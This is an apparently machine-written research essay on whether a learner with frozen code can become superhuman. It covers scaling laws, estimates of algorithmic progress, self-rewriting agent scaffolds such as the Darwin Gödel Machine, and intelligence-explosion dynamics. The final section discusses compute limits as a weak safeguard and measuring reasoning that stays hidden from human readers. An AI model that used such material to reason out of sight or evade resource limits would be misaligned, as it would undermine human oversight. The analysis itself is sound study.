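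A language model can also avoid the problem by writing and running a short program that reverses a string of any length. A model that has read about Gaussian elimination can solve the parity puzzle in the same way. Gradient descent then only has to teach the model to write the program, which it does using a large amount of text in which people explain their methods. This doesn't show how well the model could find a method that nobody has written down.

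### Learning how to learn

Meta-learning can get around a weak learning rule. In 2016, two groups, one led by Jane Wang at DeepMind and the other by Yan Duan at Berkeley and OpenAI, showed that it works for recurrent networks with frozen weights, on tasks like the game with two levers. Duan's group called this "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning."

The *outer learning rule* is the gradient descent that sets the weights, and the *inner learning rule* is the procedure that those weights carry out. The inner rule can be far better at a given kind of task than the outer rule that produced it. For example, a network trained on thousands of parity puzzles, each with a different secret subset, might learn to solve a new one from 60 examples by running something like Gaussian elimination in its activations.

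Training would still have to find elimination, and a half-built version of it may be no better than guessing. It would probably have to start with strings of two or three bits, where partial methods get some of the answers right. Goel and colleagues suggest a cruder approach for their own network, which is to try many random programs on several learning problems and keep the one that does best on average. The search then has to be done only once, since the program can be reused on later problems.

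*In-context learning* in language models is a familiar example of an inner rule. If a prompt defines ten invented words, the model can use them correctly in its answer without any change to its weights. Goel and colleagues cite experiments by Garg and colleagues (2022) in which transformers learned to run simple learning algorithms in this way. What the model learns is lost with the prompt, so in-context learning works well for adapting quickly but needs an external memory to accumulate knowledge.

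In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to get networks to learn the most general inner rule possible. They generated random programs for a universal Turing machine, ran them, and trained networks to predict the output. Most of this data comes from short programs, so a network trained on it should learn to favor simple explanations, as Solomonoff induction does. They conclude that this data can teach networks universal prediction strategies, though a real network can only approximate Solomonoff induction because its size and time are limited. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the ideal way to meta-learn from such data, which is to keep a probability for every possible distribution over programs. The paper notes that this is just as incomputable as Solomonoff induction.

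An inner rule can also change weights. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* a reinforcement learning rule that a machine had discovered. In their system, a second network takes in an agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent's next update. Many agents learn from these targets in different games, and gradient descent adjusts the second network so that the agents earn more reward. The resulting rule outperformed the best human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games, and it also worked well in games that weren't used to discover it.

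This is the best evidence so far that fixed code can produce a better learning rule than its designers could. The discovered rule is stored as weights, and the program that trains those weights never changes, so the whole system counts as a fixed learner. But people chose the games, the form of the second network and the method for improving it. The rule is also for reinforcement learning, and we can't assume that the same approach would improve how language models learn from text as much.

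### Can an unchanging outer rule keep finding better inner rules?

In principle, training can find the programs a network can run, within the limits that apply to all computable learners, because the outer rule could try every program, as Levin search does. With realistic resources, three things could slow the search.

Gradient descent, the outer rule, improves an inner rule through small changes, so it may miss a better rule that works only when several new parts are in place together. An inner rule that can itself search could help. For example, a trained model might use the mathematics it has learned to propose new learning rules, and the outer rule would only have to reward the proposals that work. The weakness of gradient descent as a search method would then matter much less.

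Detecting small improvements also takes many tests. Suppose we have 1,000 candidate rules, each with a score between 0 and 1 on every task, and want to be 99% sure of choosing one whose average is within 0.01 of the best. Under a standard worst-case bound, this takes about 244,000 test tasks, and halving the margin quadruples that number. Gradient descent avoids testing every candidate separately, and comparing candidates on the same tasks can require far fewer tasks. Even so, each test involves some actual learning, so the computation required rises as the remaining improvements get smaller. A system that rewrites its outer rule also has to run tests, unless it can prove that a change will help.

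Finally, an inner rule adapts to the tasks the outer rule uses to select it. Training on lever problems produces a learner that is good at lever problems but might do badly at learning a language. The outer rule can keep improving the inner rule only if it keeps getting new tasks that can be scored and are hard enough to separate good learners from better ones. People supplied those tasks in all of these experiments.

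## How much progress comes from compute and data, and how much from new code?

Since 2012, engineers have rewritten the training code of language models many times and trained them with far more compute and data. If most of the improvement came from compute and data, a learner with frozen code would have done nearly as well, which would support claim (b), that such a learner can get well above human level with feasible resources. If it came mostly from new code, a frozen learner would soon fall behind rivals that change their code, which is the subject of claim (c).

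### What a scaling law predicts

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. Researchers estimate its constants from many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$L$ is the average loss per token, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect predictor because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next word. The second term is the error from the network's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. A bigger network shrinks only the second term, so with a fixed amount of data the loss never falls below $E + B/D^{\beta}$.

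Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. If engineers divide a growing amount of compute $C$ sensibly between size and data, the last two terms together shrink roughly as $C^{-\gamma}$, so halving them takes $2^{1/\gamma}$ times as much compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives $\gamma = 0.154$ for Hoffmann's models and 0.093 for its own, which were trained on different text. Each halving multiplies the compute needed by 90 at 0.154 and by about 1,700 at 0.093.

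We can predict the loss of a learner with frozen code fairly well, but we can't infer from the loss what the learner will be able to do, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are routine, and a few determine whether the proof works, so a small fall in the average could include a big improvement on those few or no improvement on them.

Test scores are also a poor guide to steady progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of a system with capability $c$ on a test of difficulty $d$ as

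$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(a(c - d)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $a$ is a constant for each test. If $a = 4$, a system two units below the test's difficulty scores 0.03%, and a system one unit below scores 2%. At the test's own level the score is 50%, and one unit above it is 98%. Capability could rise at a constant rate while the score stayed near zero for a long time and then shot up.

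### Estimates of how fast the code improves

Researchers usually measure *algorithmic progress* by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same performance. If this year's code needs a third of last year's compute, progress is 3× a year. *Effective compute* is the actual compute multiplied by this gain, which is how much the old code would have needed to perform as well.

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on standard texts, and fitted a scaling law in which each weight and each token becomes more effective by a constant percentage every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about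 2.7 each year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to 3.

For 2014 to 2023, this rate implies a gain of about 22,000×, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. But no pair of models in the data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000×. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which the economist Parker Whitfill argues could make the estimate far too high.

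The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues uses test results instead of loss, with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It relates a model's capability $c$ to its training compute $C$ by

$$c = k \ln C + b,$$

where $b$ measures the quality of the code and data. To estimate $k$, the team compared models of different sizes from the same family, since they share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6×, in compute. Only twelve models from three families determined $k$, and the results for separate families ranged from 1× to 50×.

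A third method gives much higher figures. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher took several capability levels and measured how quickly the least compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. His overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Scher was measuring *catch-up*, which is how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. This is easier than advancing the frontier, because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one (*distillation*). The method is also sensitive to individual models. Scher notes that Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, a difference too large to come from a week of improvements in code.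 A commenter suspected that inefficient models like Grok 3 explained the high rates. Scher removed two such models and still got 16× and 44×. The commenter accepted this but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) is a useful check because it looks at the cost of running models rather than training them. It finds that the price of a given test score fell by 5× to 10× a year, of which better algorithms account for about 3×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses 3.22× for the same component on a test of graduate-level science, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* reviews the training estimates and estimates about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. These results indicate that software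 has improved quickly, but they don't support any single figure.

### What freezing the code would cost

Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose algorithms improve by 3× a year. Effective compute then grows by $5 \times 3 = 15$ times a year. Since capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, the share of each year's progress that a learner with frozen code would still get is

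$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 5 + \ln 3} = \frac{1.609}{2.708} \approx 59\%.$$

Five years of progress multiplies effective compute by $15^5$, or about 760,000. If the code is frozen, physical compute has to provide the whole increase, which would take $5/0.594$, or about 8.4 years, at the same rate of growth.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source of the estimate | Share left with frozen code | Time for five years of progress |
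|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 59% | 8.4 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 47% | 10.6 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 41% | 12.2 years |
| 60× | MIRI, catch-up | 28% | 17.7 years |

The last row probably overstates the cost for a leading developer, because it uses a rate for copying existing capabilities. The second row agrees well with a more direct calculation. The 2025 paper finds that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. With compute held constant, better software would have supplied about 0.30 of those units, which leaves 0.25, or 46%, for compute.

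In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland estimates that software improves 6.3× a year and compute 4.5×, so that software accounts for 55% of progress on a log scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives compute a larger role. It finds that frontier compute grew nearly 5,000×, while improvements shared by all developers contributed only 7.5×, which makes compute about 81% of the two combined on the same scale. However, this leaves out techniques private to one developer, and the study finds that developers differ by up to 61× in the compute they need for the same capability.

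By most of these estimates, freezing the code roughly halves the rate of progress. This is fairly encouraging for claim (b) and discouraging for claim (c). If better code cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, then after five years a rival that kept improving its code would need only $1/3^5$, or 1/243, of the frozen learner's compute to match it.

### Gains that grow with scale

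The calculation assumes that better code saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small networks with and without the main inventions of the period. Most of these, such as better ways of normalizing activations, saved less than half of the compute, and the saving didn't depend on network size.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different. To reach an easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Suppose the reducible loss falls as $C^{-a}$ with old code and as $C^{-b}$ with new code, where $b$ is larger. The compute advantage of the new code is then proportional to

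$$C^{\,1 - a/b}.$$

If $a = 0.08$ and $b = 0.10$, the advantage grows as $C^{0.2}$, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes it four times as large. A learner with the wrong architecture would therefore fall further behind as everyone's compute grew, even if nobody invented anything new.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 compute budgets and estimate that replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gave a gain of 352×. They attribute another 3.7× to a better balance between network size and data, and 2.6× to everything else they counted. These gains multiply to about 3,360× since 2012, or 2.1× a year. At that rate, freezing the code would preserve 68% of yearly progress.

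How much progress a learner misses by freezing its code therefore depends heavily on when the code is frozen. Code frozen as an LSTM in 2012 would have missed nearly all of these gains, while an early transformer would have missed only the 2.6×, because network size and data count as resources, not code. Nobody knows whether today's transformers will also have a successor that scales better. If they do, code frozen now could fall far behind too.

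Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with fewer than $10^{17}$ operations, so their estimates for more than $10^{22}$ are a large extrapolation. They also didn't test better data experimentally, and left out improvements to the training that follows pretraining.

Scale also makes the contributions of code and compute hard to separate. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by researchers at the University of Chicago, who found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If compute had not grown, people would probably have discovered less of the new code.

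### Better data counted as better code

In these estimates, algorithmic progress includes every improvement that doesn't come from more compute, such as better training data. A fixed learner can use better data without any change to its code, so some of this progress would still be available to it.

Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for a large part of the progress in training efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and progress of 10× a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Their architectures don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. But developers had also moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and they increasingly used text written by other models. Distillation can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training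 compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose software improves by 10× a year and half of this, on a log scale, comes from better data. Better data then contributes a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2×, and a learner with frozen code would keep 71% of yearly progress instead of 41%. It would make five years of progress in about seven years rather than twelve. Nobody has measured the split, and some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast progress. Still, the table probably understates how much progress a frozen learner would keep if its teachers kept improving its data.

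### Data, money and power

If better algorithms triple effective compute each year, a learner that adopts them needs about 3,100 times today's physical compute to reach the level projected for five years from now. A frozen learner needs about 760,000 times today's physical compute to reach the same level, and it could run out of data, money or electricity first.

Under Hoffmann's law, data should grow roughly as the square root of compute, so the changing learner would need about 56 times today's data and the frozen one about 870 times. People don't write new text nearly that fast, so most of the data would have to come from other sources, such as the learner's own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Such problems are most common in fields like mathematics and programming.

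Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar improves about 1.5× a year, so increasing compute 5× a year requires spending to grow about 3.3× a year. At that rate, if a training run costs $100 million today, its counterpart in five years would cost about $41 billion. With frozen code, the run that reached the same capability after 8.4 years would cost about $2.5 trillion. Growth would almost certainly slow before then, so the frozen learner would take much longer than 8.4 years.

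Power sets a similar limit. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes $10^{12}$ operations per joule as a reasonable figure for hardware in 2026. A run of $10^{26}$ operations then uses $10^{14}$ joules, or about 12 megawatts for 100 days. At that efficiency, a run with 3,100 times the compute would need 36 gigawatts over the same period, and one with 760,000 times the compute would need 8,800 gigawatts, about the output of 8,800 large nuclear reactors. With chips ten times as efficient, the largest run would still need 880 gigawatts.

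Better chips help a frozen learner without changing its code. If the yearly budget of physical resources stays constant, ten years supply ten times as much total compute as the first year when the efficiency of the whole system never improves, and about 89 times as much when it doubles every two years (*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, 2026). A frozen learner would have to get these doublings entirely from its hardware and the software that runs it, while a rival could also get them by improving its learning algorithm. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that such algorithmic progress would also weaken any safety rule based on a fixed amount of training compute.

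### Intelligence as the logarithm of compute

The August 2026 LessWrong post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that ten times the effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. The estimate comes from matching two curves: AI systems typically go from failing a test to passing it as effective compute grows about tenfold, and on some IQ tests, the chance that people answer a given question correctly rises in a similar way over about 50 IQ points.

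This fits the scaling law, although the formula is different. If the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, every tenfold increase in compute divides it by the same factor, and the author claims that each such division adds about the same amount of intelligence. At 50 points per tenfold increase, compute growth of 5× a year adds 35 points a year, and growth of 15× adds 59.

The author argues that this makes extreme superintelligence much harder to reach than people often assume. Going from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 would take 18 factors of ten. Better processors might supply about five before reaching physical limits on heat, and better algorithms perhaps another five. The rest would have to come from more power and resources, and data centers already use about 1% of the world's electricity.

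On the same figures, a fixed learner could still improve a great deal. With its code frozen, it would lose the five factors of ten from algorithms but keep the five from processors and perhaps two from using more power. Those seven factors would add about 350 points. If the scale means anything at that level, this is far above any human and would satisfy claim (b). The author estimates that the learner would also need over 3,000 times as much data, some of it better than any human could produce. The author expects this to slow AI progress beyond the human range, especially in subjects where answers are hard to check.

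A commenter objected that the test curves get their shape largely because people choose tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for current systems, and doubted that extending the curves meant anything. The author replied that the curves are symmetrical and of similar width only when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so this is the simplest way to describe them. That is a fair reason to use the scale for existing systems, but it isn't much evidence about IQ 450, since there are no good statistics on human IQ above about 145.

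Another commenter asked how much each extra IQ point would be worth. The author agreed that this varies a great deal, so a linear rise in IQ could have sudden effects. An extra 30 points might raise the chance of solving a hard problem from under 5% to over 50%, and the first system to reach a new level would probably find many valuable problems that nobody had been able to solve.

The author also mentions a comparison between people that makes raw compute look less important. Two people 50 IQ points apart should differ tenfold in effective compute, but human brains don't differ nearly that much in size or energy use. The author suggests that the smarter person's brain may use its resources more efficiently, have learned from better experience, or devote more of its neurons to abstract thought. If efficiency explains much of the difference, code differences no larger than those between two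 people's brains might leave one learner needing ten times the hardware to match another.

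## What systems gain by rewriting themselves or building successors

People wrote nearly all of the code behind the efficiency gains since 2012. A system that writes such code itself would have an advantage over a fixed learner only if it found improvements that its designers had missed, or found them sooner. Researchers have built several systems that rewrite parts of themselves, but most of these change only the scaffold around a language model and leave the model frozen. (Many papers call the scaffold a *harness*.)

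### One model with two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

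The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter adds two features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI had tested the same two features in July on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

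These features mattered more for Astra than how long it reasoned. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness, 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, because both scores came from that harness.

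This is a very large gain for a frozen model, but it didn't come from self-modification, because people designed both features and a fixed learner could have had them from the start. OpenAI also trains its models to work with these features, so the Standard harness partly takes away something the model normally relies on.

Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes. In a third scaffold, which let it run programs, it wrote a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat, modeled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. None of this changed the code that runs Astra, so it counts as learning rather than self-modification.

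### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine does edit its own scaffold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaced its proofs with tests. They started with one simple programming agent, built around a frozen language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing whole files. The system then repeats a cycle:

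1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. It analyzes the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

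After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its test tasks from SWE-bench, up from 20% for the starting agent. SWE-bench uses real software projects. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file, replace exact strings, and make several attempts and choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

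The team also ran versions with parts of the design removed. (The Polyglot scores here are for a sample of 50 tasks.)

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive: the latest agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

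When the starting agent makes every edit, the editor never improves, so the process isn't recursive. This version still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, about three fifths of the gain on each. Recursion seems to account for the rest, although the difference on Polyglot is only five tasks. Removing the archive lowered performance far more than removing recursion did, and the archive is a fixed procedure that people wrote and the system can't change.

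Changing the model could also help more than rewriting the scaffold. The Polyglot tests used OpenAI's o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the starting agent instead, it scored 32.0%, slightly more than o3-mini reached after 80 rounds of rewriting. The rewritten scaffold added only 1.3 points to Claude's score, apparently because it fixed problems that o3-mini had and Claude didn't. The scaffold from the SWE-bench run transferred much better, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. How much a rewritten scaffold adds therefore depends on how badly the original suited the model.

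### Editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the handwritten procedure for deciding what to change next stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and an editor, which rewrites the whole program, including itself. The language model is still frozen.

On programming tasks, hyperagents improved about as much as the original system. They did much better on other tasks, where the original's fixed instructions were of little use. In a test of predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, hyperagents went from 0% to 71%, while a version with an unchanging editor stayed at 0%. But the starting agent scored 0% only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. When people rewrote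 the original system's instructions for the new tasks by hand, it reached 59%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference from 71%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the editors had learned anything general. They moved hyperagents trained on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each editor and let it make 50 attempts to improve a task agent. The original editor typically produced no improvement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained editor raised the score by 0.62 when it started with the original task agent and by 0.63 when it started with its own.

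This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving things. The trained editors had added a record of every version's scores and a memory for conclusions. In one entry, an editor noted that a recent change had made the agent accept 94% of papers, and proposed stricter criteria. But the editors were frozen during this test, so their skill didn't depend on further self-modification. A designer who thought of these features could include them in a fixed scaffold, and the conclusions are just text in memory.

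The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 rounds of changing themselves, hyperagents with earlier training reached 0.64 on the mathematics task and those without it reached 0.61, which wasn't a significant difference. Earlier self-improvement gave the first group a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that it raised the level they could reach. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't yet show unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The tasks, the scoring and the method for choosing parents all stayed fixed in the main experiments.

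Other successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine change how it searches. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares attempts already in the archive to find which changes helped, without running more tests.

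### Gains that don't carry over

A system that keeps editing its scaffold to score well on the same tasks may get better at those tasks and little else. It may also keep edits that scored well by chance. Suppose it tries 20 edits that have no effect, and each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will appear to raise the score by about 3.7 points on average.

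Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *RRSI* that earlier methods kept little of their gain on unfamiliar benchmarks, and that several ended up below the scaffold they started with. Their method limits the number of edits in each proposal, rejects edits that mention particular test tasks, and accepts extra running costs only if the score rises enough to justify them. With Claude Opus 4.8 frozen throughout, scores rose 6.0 points on the programming benchmark used to improve the scaffold and 1.8 on one that had not been used. In engineering design, the gains were 4.9 and 4.3 points. These gains are much smaller than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, perhaps because the starting scaffolds were better.

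Other results vary. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains on practice tasks and unseen tasks for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a scaffold gained 0.12 on its three practice tasks and 0.06 on similar ones, with no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) finds that adding practice tasks doesn't consistently produce better scaffolds with existing methods.

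The frozen model also limits how much a system can gain by rewriting its scaffold. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had a frozen model rewrite its own scaffold for a set of text-based games. Its score rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI, a game about following simple instructions, and by 33.0 on the survival game Crafter, but it didn't improve on NetHack, a very complicated dungeon game. Zhou allowed the model to reason while it rewrote the scaffold but not while it played, so some of the gain may come from doing the reasoning in advance and storing it as code. Zhou also cites work by Wang and colleagues suggesting that using more computation on each task may help as much as evolving a scaffold.

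Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that a system with a frozen model will eventually hit a ceiling, though new tools and ways of dividing up a task can extend what it reaches before then. He proposes an experiment to test this but doesn't run it. He did find that a majority of 30 agents from one model family failed the same 23 of 55 tasks, and that there was at least one task that all 30 failed, so adding more similar agents may not help much. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a ceiling from the resources needed to check whether an edit that fixes one failure has broken something that used to work.

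So far, editing the scaffold has helped most when the original scaffold was poor and the model already had most of the ability a task required. These results do little to weaken the case for a fixed learner that starts with a good scaffold and keeps learning.

### Weights that keep changing

To keep learning for years, a fixed learner would probably have to keep updating its weights, but a network trained by ordinary gradient descent can get worse at learning new things. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Nature* in 2024 and called it *loss of plasticity*, which is different from forgetting old tasks. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. In some runs, its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the accuracy of a simple linear model.

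One cause is easy to see in the mathematics. Many networks use units that output

$$\max(0, z),$$

where $z$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If training pushes a unit's weights so far that $z$ is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. A small change to its weights then makes no difference to the loss, so gradient descent leaves them alone and the unit stays dead. As more units die, the network has fewer left to learn with.

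Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, regularly gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least useful units. Networks trained this way kept learning. Constantly shrinking all the weights a little and adding some noise also helped. People made these changes to the learning rule, and the new rule needs no further changes. So a fixed learner with the wrong rule can stop learning, and a better fixed rule can prevent this, at least in these experiments. But the experiments used thousands of small picture tasks, which are very different from years of varied work by a large language model.

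Continual learning is still a weak point in 2026. The best results with frozen models rely on memory outside the weights, such as Astra's notes and the hyperagents' stored conclusions. *Hyperagents* cites several systems that train on data they generate themselves, but its own experiments don't update the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also leaves updating the model for later, because training a large model takes so much computation. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord names continual learning as a skill an AI might still lack even if it could do routine computer work with perfect reliability.

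### AI systems that help build their successors

Building a successor can change everything at once, including the architecture, the learning rule and the weights. AI companies already use their models for part of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure.

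Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Even if Claude worked instantly, it would have to do half of the total work to double the pace. If it did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take 74% of the original time, so progress would be only $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger if Claude also helps with the work it doesn't lead, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking its work. In a separate analysis that month, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet self-sustaining.

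### How quickly the loop turns

Claim (c), about keeping pace with rivals that change their code, depends mainly on what happens if these loops speed up. Many models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous. If capability $A$ grows at a rate proportional to $A^r$ with $r$ above 1, it reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord points out that real improvement comes in steps, because someone or something has to design, build and test each new system. He calls the time for one step the *generation time*.

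Let $T_n$ be the duration of the $n$-th step and $\Delta A_n$ the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability goes to infinity in a finite time if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

The system has to complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, and their gains have to add up without limit. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example of how this could happen. Suppose researchers who are themselves AIs take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only four years.

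If every step must take at least some minimum time, such as a week, capability stays finite at every moment, no matter how much each step improves it. Growth may still be faster than exponential. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. A scaffold can be ready for testing in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades. He also thinks it very unlikely that an agent with a fixed model could keep growing just by redesigning its own scaffold, because so much of what makes it capable would stay the same.

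A system that rewrites itself can leave a fixed learner far behind even if its growth is finite. Suppose each new generation of its code gets the same results with a third of the compute. If a generation takes a year, the system's efficiency grows 3× a year relative to the fixed learner's, which is close to common estimates of recent human-led progress. If a generation takes a month and the gain per generation stays the same, the yearly gain is $3^{12}$, or about 530,000×. But if each monthly generation improves efficiency by only 10%, the yearly gain is $1.1^{12}$, or about 3.1×, almost the same as from one yearly generation that gains 3×.

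The lead might also stop growing. If the first generation gains a factor of 3, the next $\sqrt{3}$, the next $\sqrt[4]{3}$ and so on, the total can never exceed

$$3^{\,1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \cdots} = 3^2 = 9.$$

A fixed learner whose physical compute grows 5× a year would make up a ninefold gap in about 1.4 years. If the rival's compute kept growing too, the fixed learner would stay behind by a constant factor in compute. Ord similarly expects self-improving systems to grow rapidly at first and then plateau as they run out of possible improvements.

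The period before that plateau could still matter a great deal. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. After the first year, a competitor still working at the old pace would be nine years behind. He recommends that AI companies report their generation times, though even good measurements over a limited period can't show how far the growth will go, because later gains may be larger or smaller than early ones.

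## Limits on computation as a safeguard

Even if self-modification were banned, a fixed learner could become more capable through more data, a larger network and longer reasoning. To hold it back, people would have to limit its resources. Strictly speaking, any memory limit ends universality, because universal computation requires memory of arbitrary size, as Lewandowski and colleagues note. A time limit also limits memory, since a machine that runs for a million steps can use at most about a million squares of its tape.

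Limiting computation is a weak safeguard because a machine with limited computation can still be far better than people. AlphaZero had only one minute per move when it beat Stockfish, which was already much stronger at chess than any person. A useful limit has to be lower than the amount of computation that dangerous abilities require, and nobody knows that amount. The limit's usefulness also depends on which computation it covers.

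### Reasoning that never becomes text

A standard transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much reasoning a model can do without showing it. The measure, *opaque serial depth*, is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read.

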